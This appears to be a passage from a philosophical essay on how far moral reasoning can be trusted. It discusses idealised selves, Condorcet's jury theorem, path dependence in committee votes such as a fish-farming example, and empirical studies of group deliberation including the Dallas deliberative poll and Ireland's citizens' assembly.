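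Horne's own solution is to let the actual person decide which ideal self counts. It is the one she would choose to become if she could survey them all, and she should do what that self would want her to do. Horne compares that self to a trustee, who acts in the person's interest but is not bound to follow her present wishes. Although the reason for idealising is that people are ignorant and irrational, Horne argues that the actual person cannot choose badly by those standards, because all the candidates are already informed and coherent. The altruist could then choose a self who knows everything in the novel and remains an altruist, if there is one.

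This is an attractive account of how people decide what to become. To remove indeterminacy, however, it has to assume, as Horne openly does, that the person would respond in a determinate way if she could see all the candidates. There is reason to doubt this, because even trained philosophers change their verdicts on two trolley cases depending on which comes first, and the environmentalist would be looking at an enormous number of possible lives. If she considered the marine biologist first, the terrorist might repel her, and if she considered the terrorist first, the biologist might look timid. Her choice of a self to settle the path dependence would then itself depend on the path.

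Carlsmith accepts something like this result. In his view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person may consult or ignore, and at some point she has to create her values by choosing. He admits that he has not worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. On this view, a better-informed self cannot supply a standard for measuring the reliability of moral reasoning.

### Evidence for a realist

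A moral realist can readily answer Enoch's question. She wants a calmer and better-informed judge because such a judge is more likely to be right, just as a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. She does not need a final recipe for idealisation or a single idealised self, because on her view the verdicts of such selves don't make anything true. If two of them disagree, that is only a reason not to rely on either. Borrowing standards from physics and mathematics also makes more sense for her, since she thinks that ethics too has truths to find.

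She still has to show that an improvement makes moral judgments more accurate. Correcting factual errors clearly helps when a moral conclusion depends on them, as when someone supports a punishment because he believes it deters crime. The benefit of other improvements, even time to reflect, is less certain. The participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect were influenced by the order of the cases as much as everyone else.

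Nobody can observe an idealised self. Dora has to use her present judgment to guess what hers would say, so the guess may only repeat what she already thinks. The question is most informative when the improvement is small enough for her to carry out or to see in someone else. For example, she could stay at the convent for a month, or ask what her friends think now that she has told them about the teacher.

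The realist can also treat the novel differently. Its power to convert her is evidence for egoism only if it would be more likely to convert her if egoism were true. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(converted if egoism is true) / P(converted if egoism is false).

Suppose she gives egoism a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the novel would convert readers like her equally often whether egoism is true or false, learning that it would convert her should leave her at 10 per cent. If the probability of conversion were 0.9 if egoism is true and 0.3 if it is false, her odds should rise to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. She cannot measure these probabilities, but she can look for evidence about them, such as whether the book's case for egoism still persuades anyone when a friend sets it out in plain prose, or whether the book mostly converts readers who have just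 been through a divorce.

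## Settling moral questions by vote

Someone who doubts her own moral judgment can ask other people for theirs and, if they disagree, go with the majority. Parliaments and ethics committees regularly settle moral questions by vote. Voting could be a reliable way to find the correct answer, or just a fair way to end an argument.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for reliability goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability r of being right, r is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

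P = Σ C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. P rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

If three voters each have r = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101. The majority of 101 voters is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is unlikely because we expect about 61 correct votes.

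If r is 0.4, the same formula gives 0.25 for 11 voters and 0.02 for 101. A large electorate in which everyone leans slightly towards the wrong answer is almost certain to choose it. If we knew that r was 0.4, we could do the opposite of whatever the electorate decided, but we can't learn this from the result of the vote. In a large vote, we would expect a split of about 60 to 40 whether each voter's probability of being right was 0.6 or 0.4.

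The assumption that all voters are equally likely to be right also matters. If one person is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6, a majority of the three is right with probability 0.79, so the group would do better to let the first person decide. But people disagree about who is most reliable on moral questions.

### Voters with a common upbringing

Independence fails in almost any real electorate. Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another, so a secret ballot does not ensure independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. If the first juror favours acquittal, the sun is probably out, so the second is more likely to favour it too, even if they have never spoken. Schools, newspapers and religious teaching can affect moral opinions in the same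 way, and for longer. In the extreme case, where most voters blindly copy one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

Suppose that the influences voters share favour the truth on three questions in four, and that each voter is right on those questions with probability 0.7. On the other questions the shared influences are misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. Apart from these influences, the voters err independently. The average voter is right 60 per cent of the time, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A majority vote is right with probability 0.71 among 11 voters and 0.75 among 101. If each voter had a 0.6 chance of being right on every question and all errors were independent, the figure for 101 voters would be 0.98. With the shared influences, adding voters cannot raise the figure above 0.75, because the majority in a large group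 is nearly always wrong when those influences are misleading.

This is an instance of a more general theorem in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), which concludes that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem replaces Condorcet's assumption about competence with a weaker one. Voters may do worse than chance in some circumstances, provided that their probability of being right exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared influences favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

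One could restore Condorcet's conclusion by assuming that voters do better than chance whatever influences they share. That assumption is hard to believe about morality, because whole societies have agreed on views that their descendants find appalling. The more modest theorem is easier to accept, but the accuracy it implies for majority votes depends on how often a shared upbringing misleads people about moral questions, and nobody has measured that.

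The wording of the ballot is another influence that all voters share. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem, changing the wording reversed the majority's choice, so the result of a referendum on it could have depended on who drafted the question.

Path dependence can make a vote more or less informative. If half the voters had read the two books in Anna's order and half in Ben's, the vote on whether a government may ruin a few people to benefit millions would be close, and everyone could see that the arguments alone had not settled the question. If every school assigned the evolutionary book first, the vote would be lopsided and look far more convincing, even though the voters had read the same two books.

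### Does the theorem apply to moral questions?

The theorem assumes a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Moral realists can easily accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructivists can too if the construction comes before the vote, as when a society has already settled on principles of justice and is voting on what they require. But if an answer is correct because the voters choose it, the vote resembles Rawls's series of fair bets, and there is no accuracy to calculate.

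Idealising subjectivists have a different difficulty, because the correct answer for Anna may not be correct for Ben. Some jury theorems apply to voters who each try to find out what is right for themselves. Under suitable assumptions, the majority tends to find the option that is right for most of them. This may be good enough for choosing a library's opening hours, but it is less suitable for the question about ruining a few people, since a policy that ruins a hundred and slightly benefits millions is in the interest of most voters. A later theorem is based on the sum of everyone's gains and losses. That gives the ruined people more weight, but Anna and Ben's disagreement is about whether such totals should decide the matter.

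Even if there is a correct answer, voters might not be better than chance at finding it. One argument that they are better is that if a woman thinks her considered judgments are right more often than not, and has no evidence that she is unusual, she should think the same of other people's. This argument is reasonable for moral questions in general, most of which are easy. But it gives little reason to trust voters on the contested questions that people actually put to a vote, since those may be the ones on which common intuitions mislead.

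Voters also don't need to be right more than half the time if there are more than two options. With three policies on the ballot, a large group will probably choose the best one if each voter independently picks it with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a general version of this in 2001. But voters must still be more likely to pick the best policy than each of the others, and the theorem doesn't show that they are.

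### Correct or merely legitimate

Some philosophers nevertheless defend democracy partly as a way of finding correct answers. Their general claim, as Siscoe describes it in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection* (2024), is that democracies have an advantage in identifying laws that really are just or that promote the common good. Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) treats jury theorems as an important part of the case, while others put more weight on the discussion that precedes a vote. Russell Muirhead has objected to Landemore that many political questions have no true answer to discover.

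On the opposing view, voting makes a decision legitimate because the procedure is fair, whether or not it tends to reach the right answer. Citizens disagree about justice but have to live under one set of laws, and a vote gives each of them an equal say. This view has the advantage of assuming nothing about moral truth or voters' competence.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, answers that if fairness were all that mattered, we could flip a coin instead of voting. A coin flip gives everyone the same chance of influencing the outcome, which is zero, and it costs much less than an election. Yet most people would find government by coin flip unacceptable. Estlund suggests this is because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent, so that counting them does better than chance.

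The objection is good against the bare idea of an equal chance, but a defender of fairness can reply that ignoring what people think about the laws they must obey may be disrespectful, even if their opinions are no more accurate than a coin flip. If so, an election has a value that a coin flip lacks, and that value does not depend on accuracy.

Estlund thinks there are "fatal obstacles" to applying Condorcet's theorem to democracy, and he also rejects rule by experts. Knowing best what to do doesn't entitle someone to force others to obey, since they may reasonably doubt that she knows best. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner whom he privately believes to be innocent, and a vigilante should not punish a man whom the jury has acquitted. These duties hold, within limits, even if the jury was wrong, but they would not hold if courts reached their verdicts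 at random. Similarly, a democratic law can bind people who are right to think it unjust, provided that the procedure has some tendency to produce good laws and that people with reasonable views can all recognise this.

The comparison with juries is helpful, but it also shows how much Estlund has to assume. DNA tests have proved some convictions wrong without relying on the jury's opinion of the defendant. No similar test exists for a parliament's decision about euthanasia, so even the modest tendency Estlund needs is difficult to establish. Anyone who offers a list of good and bad laws as evidence is relying on moral judgments that some voters would reject.

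Estlund concedes that a vote gives a person who wants to know what is right no strong reason to believe that the result is correct, though it may give her a moral reason to comply with it. If Ben loses the vote on ruining the few, he may have to comply with the policy, but he can go on thinking that it is wrong.

### Three people vote on fish farming

So far, each vote has concerned a single question. Answers to moral questions usually rest on reasons, and a group may vote on those too. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Karim sit on a committee that must judge three propositions.

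| | p: Fish feel pain | If p then q | q: This way of farming fish is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas | Yes | No | No |
| Karim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Jonas thinks that fish feel pain but that this does not make the farming wrong, and Karim thinks that the farming would be wrong if fish felt pain, which he doubts. Yet the majority accepts that fish feel pain and that the farming is wrong if they do, while rejecting the conclusion that it is wrong. These three verdicts cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The pattern of votes comes from *Judgment aggregation* (List 2012), which uses the example of a government deciding whether it can afford to spend more on education. If each of three people held one of the four consistent combinations of views at random, the problem would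 arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent.

Committees often avoid contradicting themselves by treating earlier decisions as binding. List (2004) analyses such a rule in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. The group considers the propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions imply an answer, it adopts that answer; otherwise it follows the vote. The outcome is always consistent, but in the fish case it depends on which proposition comes last.

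| Last proposition | What the committee concludes | Whose views these are |
|---|---|---|
| q | Fish feel pain, and the farming is wrong | Ines's |
| If p then q | Fish feel pain, but this does not make the farming wrong | Jonas's |
| p | The farming would be wrong if fish felt pain, but they don't | Karim's |

The members hold the same opinions in every row, but whoever sets the order of votes can choose whose opinions the committee adopts. At most one row can be entirely correct, so if the order is random, the committee gets everything right at most a third of the time. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014) studies the set of consistent views that a group can reach through some order of majority votes, and treats the size of this set as an indication of how far path dependence could go. Here the committee can reach three of the four consistent views.

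List notes that some people regard this dependence on order as a virtue, because some propositions are prior to others. In the fish case, this rules out the row where the committee decides that farming fish is acceptable and then infers that they feel no pain, since whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, find a similar result disturbing in their own example, where a government first decides on military action and then deduces that the other country has weapons of mass destruction.

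The choice between the other two rows is harder. If the committee votes on the conditional before q, it keeps a moral principle and gives up its verdict about the farm; if it votes on q first, it does the reverse. People looking for reflective equilibrium make both kinds of revision, and the method does not specify when to make which. So when the committee chooses an agenda, it settles a disagreement about moral method without discussing it.

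Members can also manipulate the result by voting insincerely. Suppose q comes last and Jonas cares most about stopping the committee from condemning the farm. He can vote against p even though he believes it. The committee then rejects p, nothing it has accepted implies q, and q fails by two votes to one. List proves that, under majority voting, no single member can gain by voting insincerely in this way if the result would be the same in every order.

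Agenda control also affects ordinary votes between policies, where people rank options without giving reasons. Suppose Ines ranks banning the farm first, labelling its fish second and doing nothing third. Jonas ranks labelling first, doing nothing second and a ban third, while Karim ranks doing nothing first, a ban second and labelling third. Majorities then prefer a ban to labelling, labelling to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a ban. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then one between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. Condorcet discovered such cycles, and List shows that they are a special case of the inconsistency in the fish example.

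### What it costs to make the order irrelevant

List proves that the order of votes can reverse a decision if and only if the group's separate verdicts are inconsistent with one another. An individual can avoid this by having consistent views, but a group's verdicts can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. (The result assumes that initial opinions stay fixed, so it does not cover Anna, because the first book changed what she thought of the second.) List also shows that a group that decides each proposition by counting the votes on it cannot guarantee all four of these conditions: members may hold any consistent views, their votes count equally, the group reaches a verdict on everything, and the order makes no difference. In the 2002 working paper that preceded the article, he considers giving up each of the first three.

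The group could stop requiring a verdict on every proposition. If it accepts only what everyone accepts, the order never matters, but a single member can block anything. In the fish case, the committee would decide nothing.

A less demanding rule, requiring more than two thirds of the votes, is enough to prevent contradictions in the fish case. If more than two thirds of a group accepted p, more than two thirds accepted "if p then q", and more than two thirds rejected q, fewer than a third would dissent from each verdict. At least one member would then have to agree with all three, which no consistent person can do. The threshold has to rise when the shortest contradictions involve more propositions. According to Dietrich and List, it must exceed (z − 1)/z, where z is the number of propositions in the largest set that is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed.

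However, a two-thirds rule does not remove path dependence completely. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 share Ines's views, 30 share Jonas's and 30 share Karim's. Both p and the conditional receive 70 votes and pass. If q comes last, the group must accept it as a consequence. If q comes first, 40 people support it and 60 oppose it, so neither side reaches the threshold and the group records no verdict. Dietrich and List show that, for propositions connected like these, unanimity is the only uniform threshold that makes the order irrelevant.

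The group could instead give up equal votes and let one consistent person decide everything. This removes the path dependence, but it also removes any benefit from consulting more than one person, and the group still has to choose who decides.

Finally, the group's members might happen to disagree in a way that keeps the majority's views consistent. Suppose they can stand in a line, for example from most to least concerned about animals, so that for each proposition all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything, and her views are consistent, so the majority's are too. Ines, Jonas and Karim cannot line up in this way, because each of them is alone on one proposition and would have to stand at an end. List suggests that some groups may have such a structure naturally and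 that others may acquire it by talking. But a group can't count on having it, and forbidding the views that don't fit would be a serious loss. Even in a group that has it, the person in the middle may be wrong.

In his later survey, List finds it more promising to stop deciding each proposition separately. A group can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. Which is more reliable depends on what the members are good at judging. Suppose the farming is wrong if and only if fish feel pain and it is wrong to cause animals such pain for cheap food. Both premises are true, and each of 101 people independently has a 0.7 chance of being right about each. If they vote on the premises, majorities will almost certainly accept both, and the group will deduce the right conclusion. But on average only 49 per cent of people will accept both premises and so condemn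 the farming, so a direct vote on the conclusion has only about a 0.42 chance of being right.

The advantage reverses if people can tell that a practice is wrong when they see it but are bad at explaining why, as some philosophers believe is true of much of morality. The committee would then do better to vote on the farm itself. To choose between the two methods, it would need to know whether its members' judgments about cases are more reliable than their judgments about principles.

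## Discussing moral questions before deciding them

The three committee members in the fish example voted without talking to one another. If they had met first, some of them might have changed their minds. Discussion makes people's errors less independent, which weakens the case for trusting a majority unless it also improves their individual judgments enough to compensate.

### How discussion could help

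Karim doubts that fish feel pain. If Ines has read the research, she can tell him about it, and the committee can then decide using what all its members know. Jonas may notice a gap in an argument that Ines has always found convincing. The committee can also hear from people whom its decision affects, such as the farm's workers. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) has an epigraph from Rawls, who wrote that exchanging opinions makes us see things from other people's standpoint and shows us the limits of our own vision.

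The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory of why groups might catch errors that their members miss. They think reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their attempts to persuade us. We are therefore lazy and one-sided when producing arguments but fairly strict when assessing someone else's. A person who reasons alone mostly finds support for what she already thinks. If the members of a group disagree, each argues for one side and the others look for faults in the argument.

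Some of the best evidence for this theory comes from logic puzzles, which most people get wrong alone and many groups get right. One member who has the answer can usually show the others why it is correct. Nobody can show in the same way whether a government may ruin a few people to benefit millions. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect groups to drop false factual claims and invalid arguments, but less reason to expect them to choose correctly between two moral views that survive criticism.

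### How it could do harm

Mercier and Sperber expect much less from a group whose members already agree, since nobody has a motive to object. In *Going to Extremes*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) describes group polarisation, in which the members of such a group usually end up at a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) summarise the two causes he gives in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

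One reason discussion can strengthen a group's initial view is that its members mostly know arguments for that side. Suppose five people lean against a policy, each knows three arguments against it and one in favour, and no two people know the same argument. After they have shared them all, each knows fifteen against and five in favour. The ratio is the same, but anyone who counts arguments now sees a margin of ten instead of two, even though nobody has reasoned badly about what they heard.

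The other cause is social comparison. People notice what others in the group think and shift their own views to fit in, or at least to avoid standing out. Even someone who cares only about the truth may copy others. If the first two speakers agree, a third who trusts each of their judgments as much as her own has reason to go along with them whatever she privately thinks, and so does everyone after her. A group of twelve that agrees in this way is no more reliable than its first two speakers, and it might have reached the opposite view if two other members had spoken first.

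Polarisation isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A group that mildly disapproved of slavery and came to condemn it outright would have polarised in Sunstein's sense.

### Like-minded groups and juries

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike. A later paper on the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), reports that even anonymous statements of opinion shifted in these ways.

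The sample was small and included no mixed groups for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift came from like-mindedness. It does bear on reliability, because the two cities moved in opposite directions, so at least one of them moved away from the right answer on each issue, wherever on the scale that answer lies.

Discussion can also favour one side because that side is easier to argue. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), a study of more than 500 mock juries, found that juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage.

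Something similar may happen with moral dilemmas. Keshmirian (2022) asked groups of four or five people whether it was acceptable to violate a moral principle to benefit the greatest number. They answered alone, then together, then alone again. When they met face to face, the groups accepted such violations more readily than their members did alone, before or after. Keshmirian suggests that deciding together briefly reduces the emotional burden of breaking a norm. People may also find it easier to argue aloud from the number who benefit than from a feeling of horror. On either explanation, a committee that records its verdict during the meeting may record a judgment its members no longer hold the next day.

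### Three people and two minutes

The largest of these experiments on moral questions took place at a public event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked 3,288 people to rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable four actions were. In one case, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. The others concerned an abortion at twenty weeks, sex between siblings, and the deletion of a computer program that seems self-aware and asks to be spared. Participants then had up to two minutes per case to try to agree on a rating in groups of three, and afterwards they answered again individually.

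Roughly three quarters of the debates ended in agreement. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of debates and more moderate in 42.5 per cent, and the moves towards moderation were somewhat larger. To check whether the changes only reflected unsteady answers, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students rate the cases twice, with a quiz about cities in between. Only 12.8 per cent of the students with extreme opinions changed them, compared with 45.5 per cent of participants with extreme opinions after a discussion.

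Groups agreed more often if the member with the middle opinion was confident and the others were not, and that member also had the most influence on the group's rating. If the three members' ratings are 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9, so a group that follows its middle member ends up more extreme than its average. Navajas and colleagues found that groups with lopsided ratings were less likely to become moderate if they reached agreement.

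Mediation of this kind is a sensible way to end a dispute, but it has little to do with who is right. A woman who rates an act 5 is the mediator if her companions chose 0 and 10 and the outlier if they chose 8 and 9, yet her opinion is equally good in both groups.

Participants also became more confident, by 0.52 points out of 10 if their group had agreed and by 0.21 if it had not. The second increase is more worrying, because these people had just failed to persuade someone, which is usually a reason to become less sure.

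### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after they discuss an issue under favourable conditions. For America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas in September 2019, and 523 completed the event. Participants received briefing material checked by experts with opposing views, talked in moderated groups of about thirteen, and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same survey questions but received no material and attended no discussions.

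The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of them. The party averages moved closer on 22 of these. On 20, they converged significantly more than in the control group, including one on which the parties ended up on the same side. The control group hardly changed. The table gives average ratings for a few proposals.

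| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Create a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
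| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On the first three proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved further. This is what one would expect if both had learned something, but also if both had responded to a slant in the material or in the people present. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

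Participants who began at 0 or 10 came closer together on all 26 proposals. People at the end of a scale can move only inwards, so some of this would have happened anyway, but the difference from the control group was significant on every proposal. The same pattern appeared in later events on climate change and democratic reform, according to Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy*.

One of the organisers told Stanford News (2021) that participants had developed empathy, and the article links the shifts in opinion to learning how a policy would affect others personally. This is some evidence that hearing from those affected matters. But the sample contained only registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants. Participants heard about them from relatives and acquaintances, and nobody knows how the discussion would have gone if undocumented immigrants had taken part.

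Most of the change in policy views did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. The long-term effects on policy views, relative to the control group, seem to have disappeared, although participants still voted differently from that group in 2020.

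Fishkin and colleagues answer that a public consultation needs people's views while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter if they later revert to their old ones. That is reasonable if the views at the end of the weekend were better. But people would revert whether they had forgotten good arguments or had since heard better ones.

### Persuasion or good company

Participants in Dallas also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. Perhaps they changed their minds partly because they had spent a pleasant weekend together.

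Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, tried to separate these influences. They randomly assigned the members of five-person groups to positions from rich to poor and asked each member to rank seven ways of dividing money. Compared with the least equal division, the most equal one gave the richest member €15.50 less, the poorest €9.50 more, and the group less in total. Some groups then discussed the choice in a ten-minute written chat. In a comparison condition, people saw what the others had chosen and spent ten minutes writing alone about the arguments. Everyone chose again, first for the same group and then for a new one.

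After the chat, the share who preferred the most equal division rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Writing alone had a much weaker effect. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that attachment to the group explains most of the change among the rich members. It doesn't explain the change among the middle members, which seems to be due to persuasion and comparison with others. The middle members were paid the same under every division, so their answers come closest to considered judgments, and it is encouraging that arguments appear to have played some part in changing them.

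### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 2016 and 2017 an Irish Citizens' Assembly considered the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which permitted abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. A Supreme Court judge chaired the assembly's 99 randomly selected members, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call*. After hearing experts over several weekends, the members decided the wording of the ballot themselves. newDemocracy's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) reports that they extended a draft list of eight possible grounds for abortion to thirteen. Letting members change the ballot partly answers the worry that whoever drafts a question decides the result.

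Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* notes that the members voted by secret ballot. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87 per cent voted against keeping the amendment as it stood. According to Her.ie, members voted 52 to 29 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of the 52, 25 would have allowed it up to week 12, 23 up to week 22, and 4 at any stage. If all 81 were ranked from most to least restrictive, the person in the middle would favour week 12, the limit the assembly recommended.

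The assembly's vote alone is no evidence that five months of discussion changed anyone's mind, because it was close to public opinion at the time. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* cites a poll from the previous month in which only 16 per cent of the public wanted to keep the amendment in its existing form. Voters approved repeal in a referendum in May 2018, which shows that the assembly had not lost touch with public opinion, but public opinion had also supported the amendment in 1983.

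### Which choices of design matter

Polarisation is most clearly connected with a group's composition. The like-minded groups in Colorado polarised on every issue. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, which assign people to groups at random, so the groups are mostly mixed. They analysed 2,601 cases, each being one group's discussion of one issue. Groups became more extreme in 45 per cent of cases, but on average they moved about 0.02 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Members' opinions became more alike in 60 per cent of cases, though only slightly. Individuals moved by 0.2 on average, so the small group changes weren't due to everyone keeping their original opinion.

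These groups also differed from the ones in Colorado in other ways, so who people talked with may not be the whole explanation. Briefing material by itself seems to have little effect on opinions. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. The material may still matter by supplying arguments for the discussion. A committee can make the material fair to both parties, but that won't add a consideration that both overlook.

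The effect of moderators is harder to judge, because Fishkin and colleagues did not compare moderated groups with unmoderated ones. More than 90 per cent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, which is reassuring about bias.

Deliberative polls also avoid asking for a group decision and forbid shows of hands during discussion. Luskin and colleagues expect group decisions and shows of hands to push people towards agreement and perhaps towards extremes, though they admit there is little systematic evidence on single design features. Keeping the final answers secret is not enough to prevent a shift towards extremes, since the anonymous answers in Colorado became more extreme too. A secret ballot protects a voter from pressure when she votes, but not from the influence of a one-sided discussion she has already heard.

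### What would count as evidence of correctness

All these studies measure what people think, how far they agree, or how long a change lasts. Some also measure knowledge. For example, *How Can You Think That?* (2013) reports that participants in a deliberative poll on Northern Ireland's schools learned the other side's arguments. None of the studies measures moral accuracy. Luskin and colleagues say that discussion should bring people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, which they would hold after unlimited information and thought, but that nobody ever observes these attitudes. If the order of considerations matters, a person may not have a single set of such attitudes.

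Discussion has a record of success on questions with checkable answers. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2018 paper by Navajas and others, in which combined answers from a few small debates were more accurate than those of a large crowd. It also lists a 2025 preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand and others, who attribute such success to groups breaking a problem into parts. These findings give the fish committee good reason to discuss whether fish feel pain, but they only indirectly support trusting the committee's view of what would follow if fish do.

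A more direct test would give separate groups the same material in different orders and see whether they reach the same view. The closest example is a deliberative poll held near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. As Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, sixteen groups were randomly assigned to discuss two topics, with either the local airport or the sharing of tax revenue between towns first. Halfway through, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, those who had discussed tax sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while the others had not changed theirs. The effect on views about the airport was smaller, probably because local newspapers had already covered it heavily.

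The experiment shows that the discussion itself can change opinions, at least on an unfamiliar topic. It was not designed to test path dependence in moral reasoning. Both topics were matters of local policy, the groups took them up in different orders rather than hearing two sets of arguments about one topic in different orders, and everyone returned to both topics on the last morning. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment on a moral question.

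An experiment on reading order would not be hard to design. Forty groups of thirteen could read Anna and Ben's two books, half the groups in each order, and discuss each book before starting the next. Because members of a group influence one another, the 520 participants would be equivalent to fewer independent people, about 520 / (1 + 12 × 0.1), or 236, if the correlation between members' answers were 0.1. Researchers should also compare groups that had the same reading order. If these groups' conclusions differed as much as those of groups with different orders, the cause would more likely be something within the discussions, such as who spoke first, than the reading order.

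Agreement among all forty groups would not prove them right, but disagreement would show that some of them were wrong. If 80 per cent of the groups that began with evolution decided that a government may ruin the few, and 40 per cent of the other groups did, then at most 60 per cent of all the groups could be right.

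## Telling from the inside that one's reasoning went wrong

Even if researchers ran that experiment and the forty groups disagreed, each participant would still have to decide how far to trust her own conclusion. She could go back over the readings and discussions to check whether she went wrong somewhere. But they would have shaped her sense of what makes a good argument, and she would be using that sense to judge them.

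1. A person judges whether her past reasoning was sound by her present standards.
2. Those standards are partly a product of that reasoning.
3. If the reasoning went wrong, it may have changed her standards so that they no longer count the mistake as a mistake.
4. So the reasoning may look sound to her whether or not it was.
5. So the fact that it looks sound is weak evidence that it was.

Anna can hardly deny the first two steps, but step 3 is less sweeping than it seems. The book on evolution changed how much weight she gives to horror, but it did not change her arithmetic or her views about misquotation, so she could still discover that its author had misreported a study. The argument is strongest when the changed standards are the ones she would need to find the mistake. Anna is in this position because she wants to know whether she was right to stop trusting her horror, and now that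 she has stopped, she will not count it as a reason to start again.

### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who, like the Roman emperor, wants above all to make other people suffer, but who has no false beliefs or conflicting aims. Suppose this Caligula was once an ordinary boy and reasoned his way to this outlook. Looking back, he would find every step convincing and regard his former sympathy as a childish confusion.

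Sharon Street accepts that a fully coherent Caligula would be making no mistake, since she thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they value. She adds that if we imagined him fully, he would be far stranger than any human tyrant, so our reactions to real tyrants are a poor guide to his case. A realist will say that Caligula is terribly wrong, but has to admit that Caligula could not discover this by looking for contradictions in his own views.

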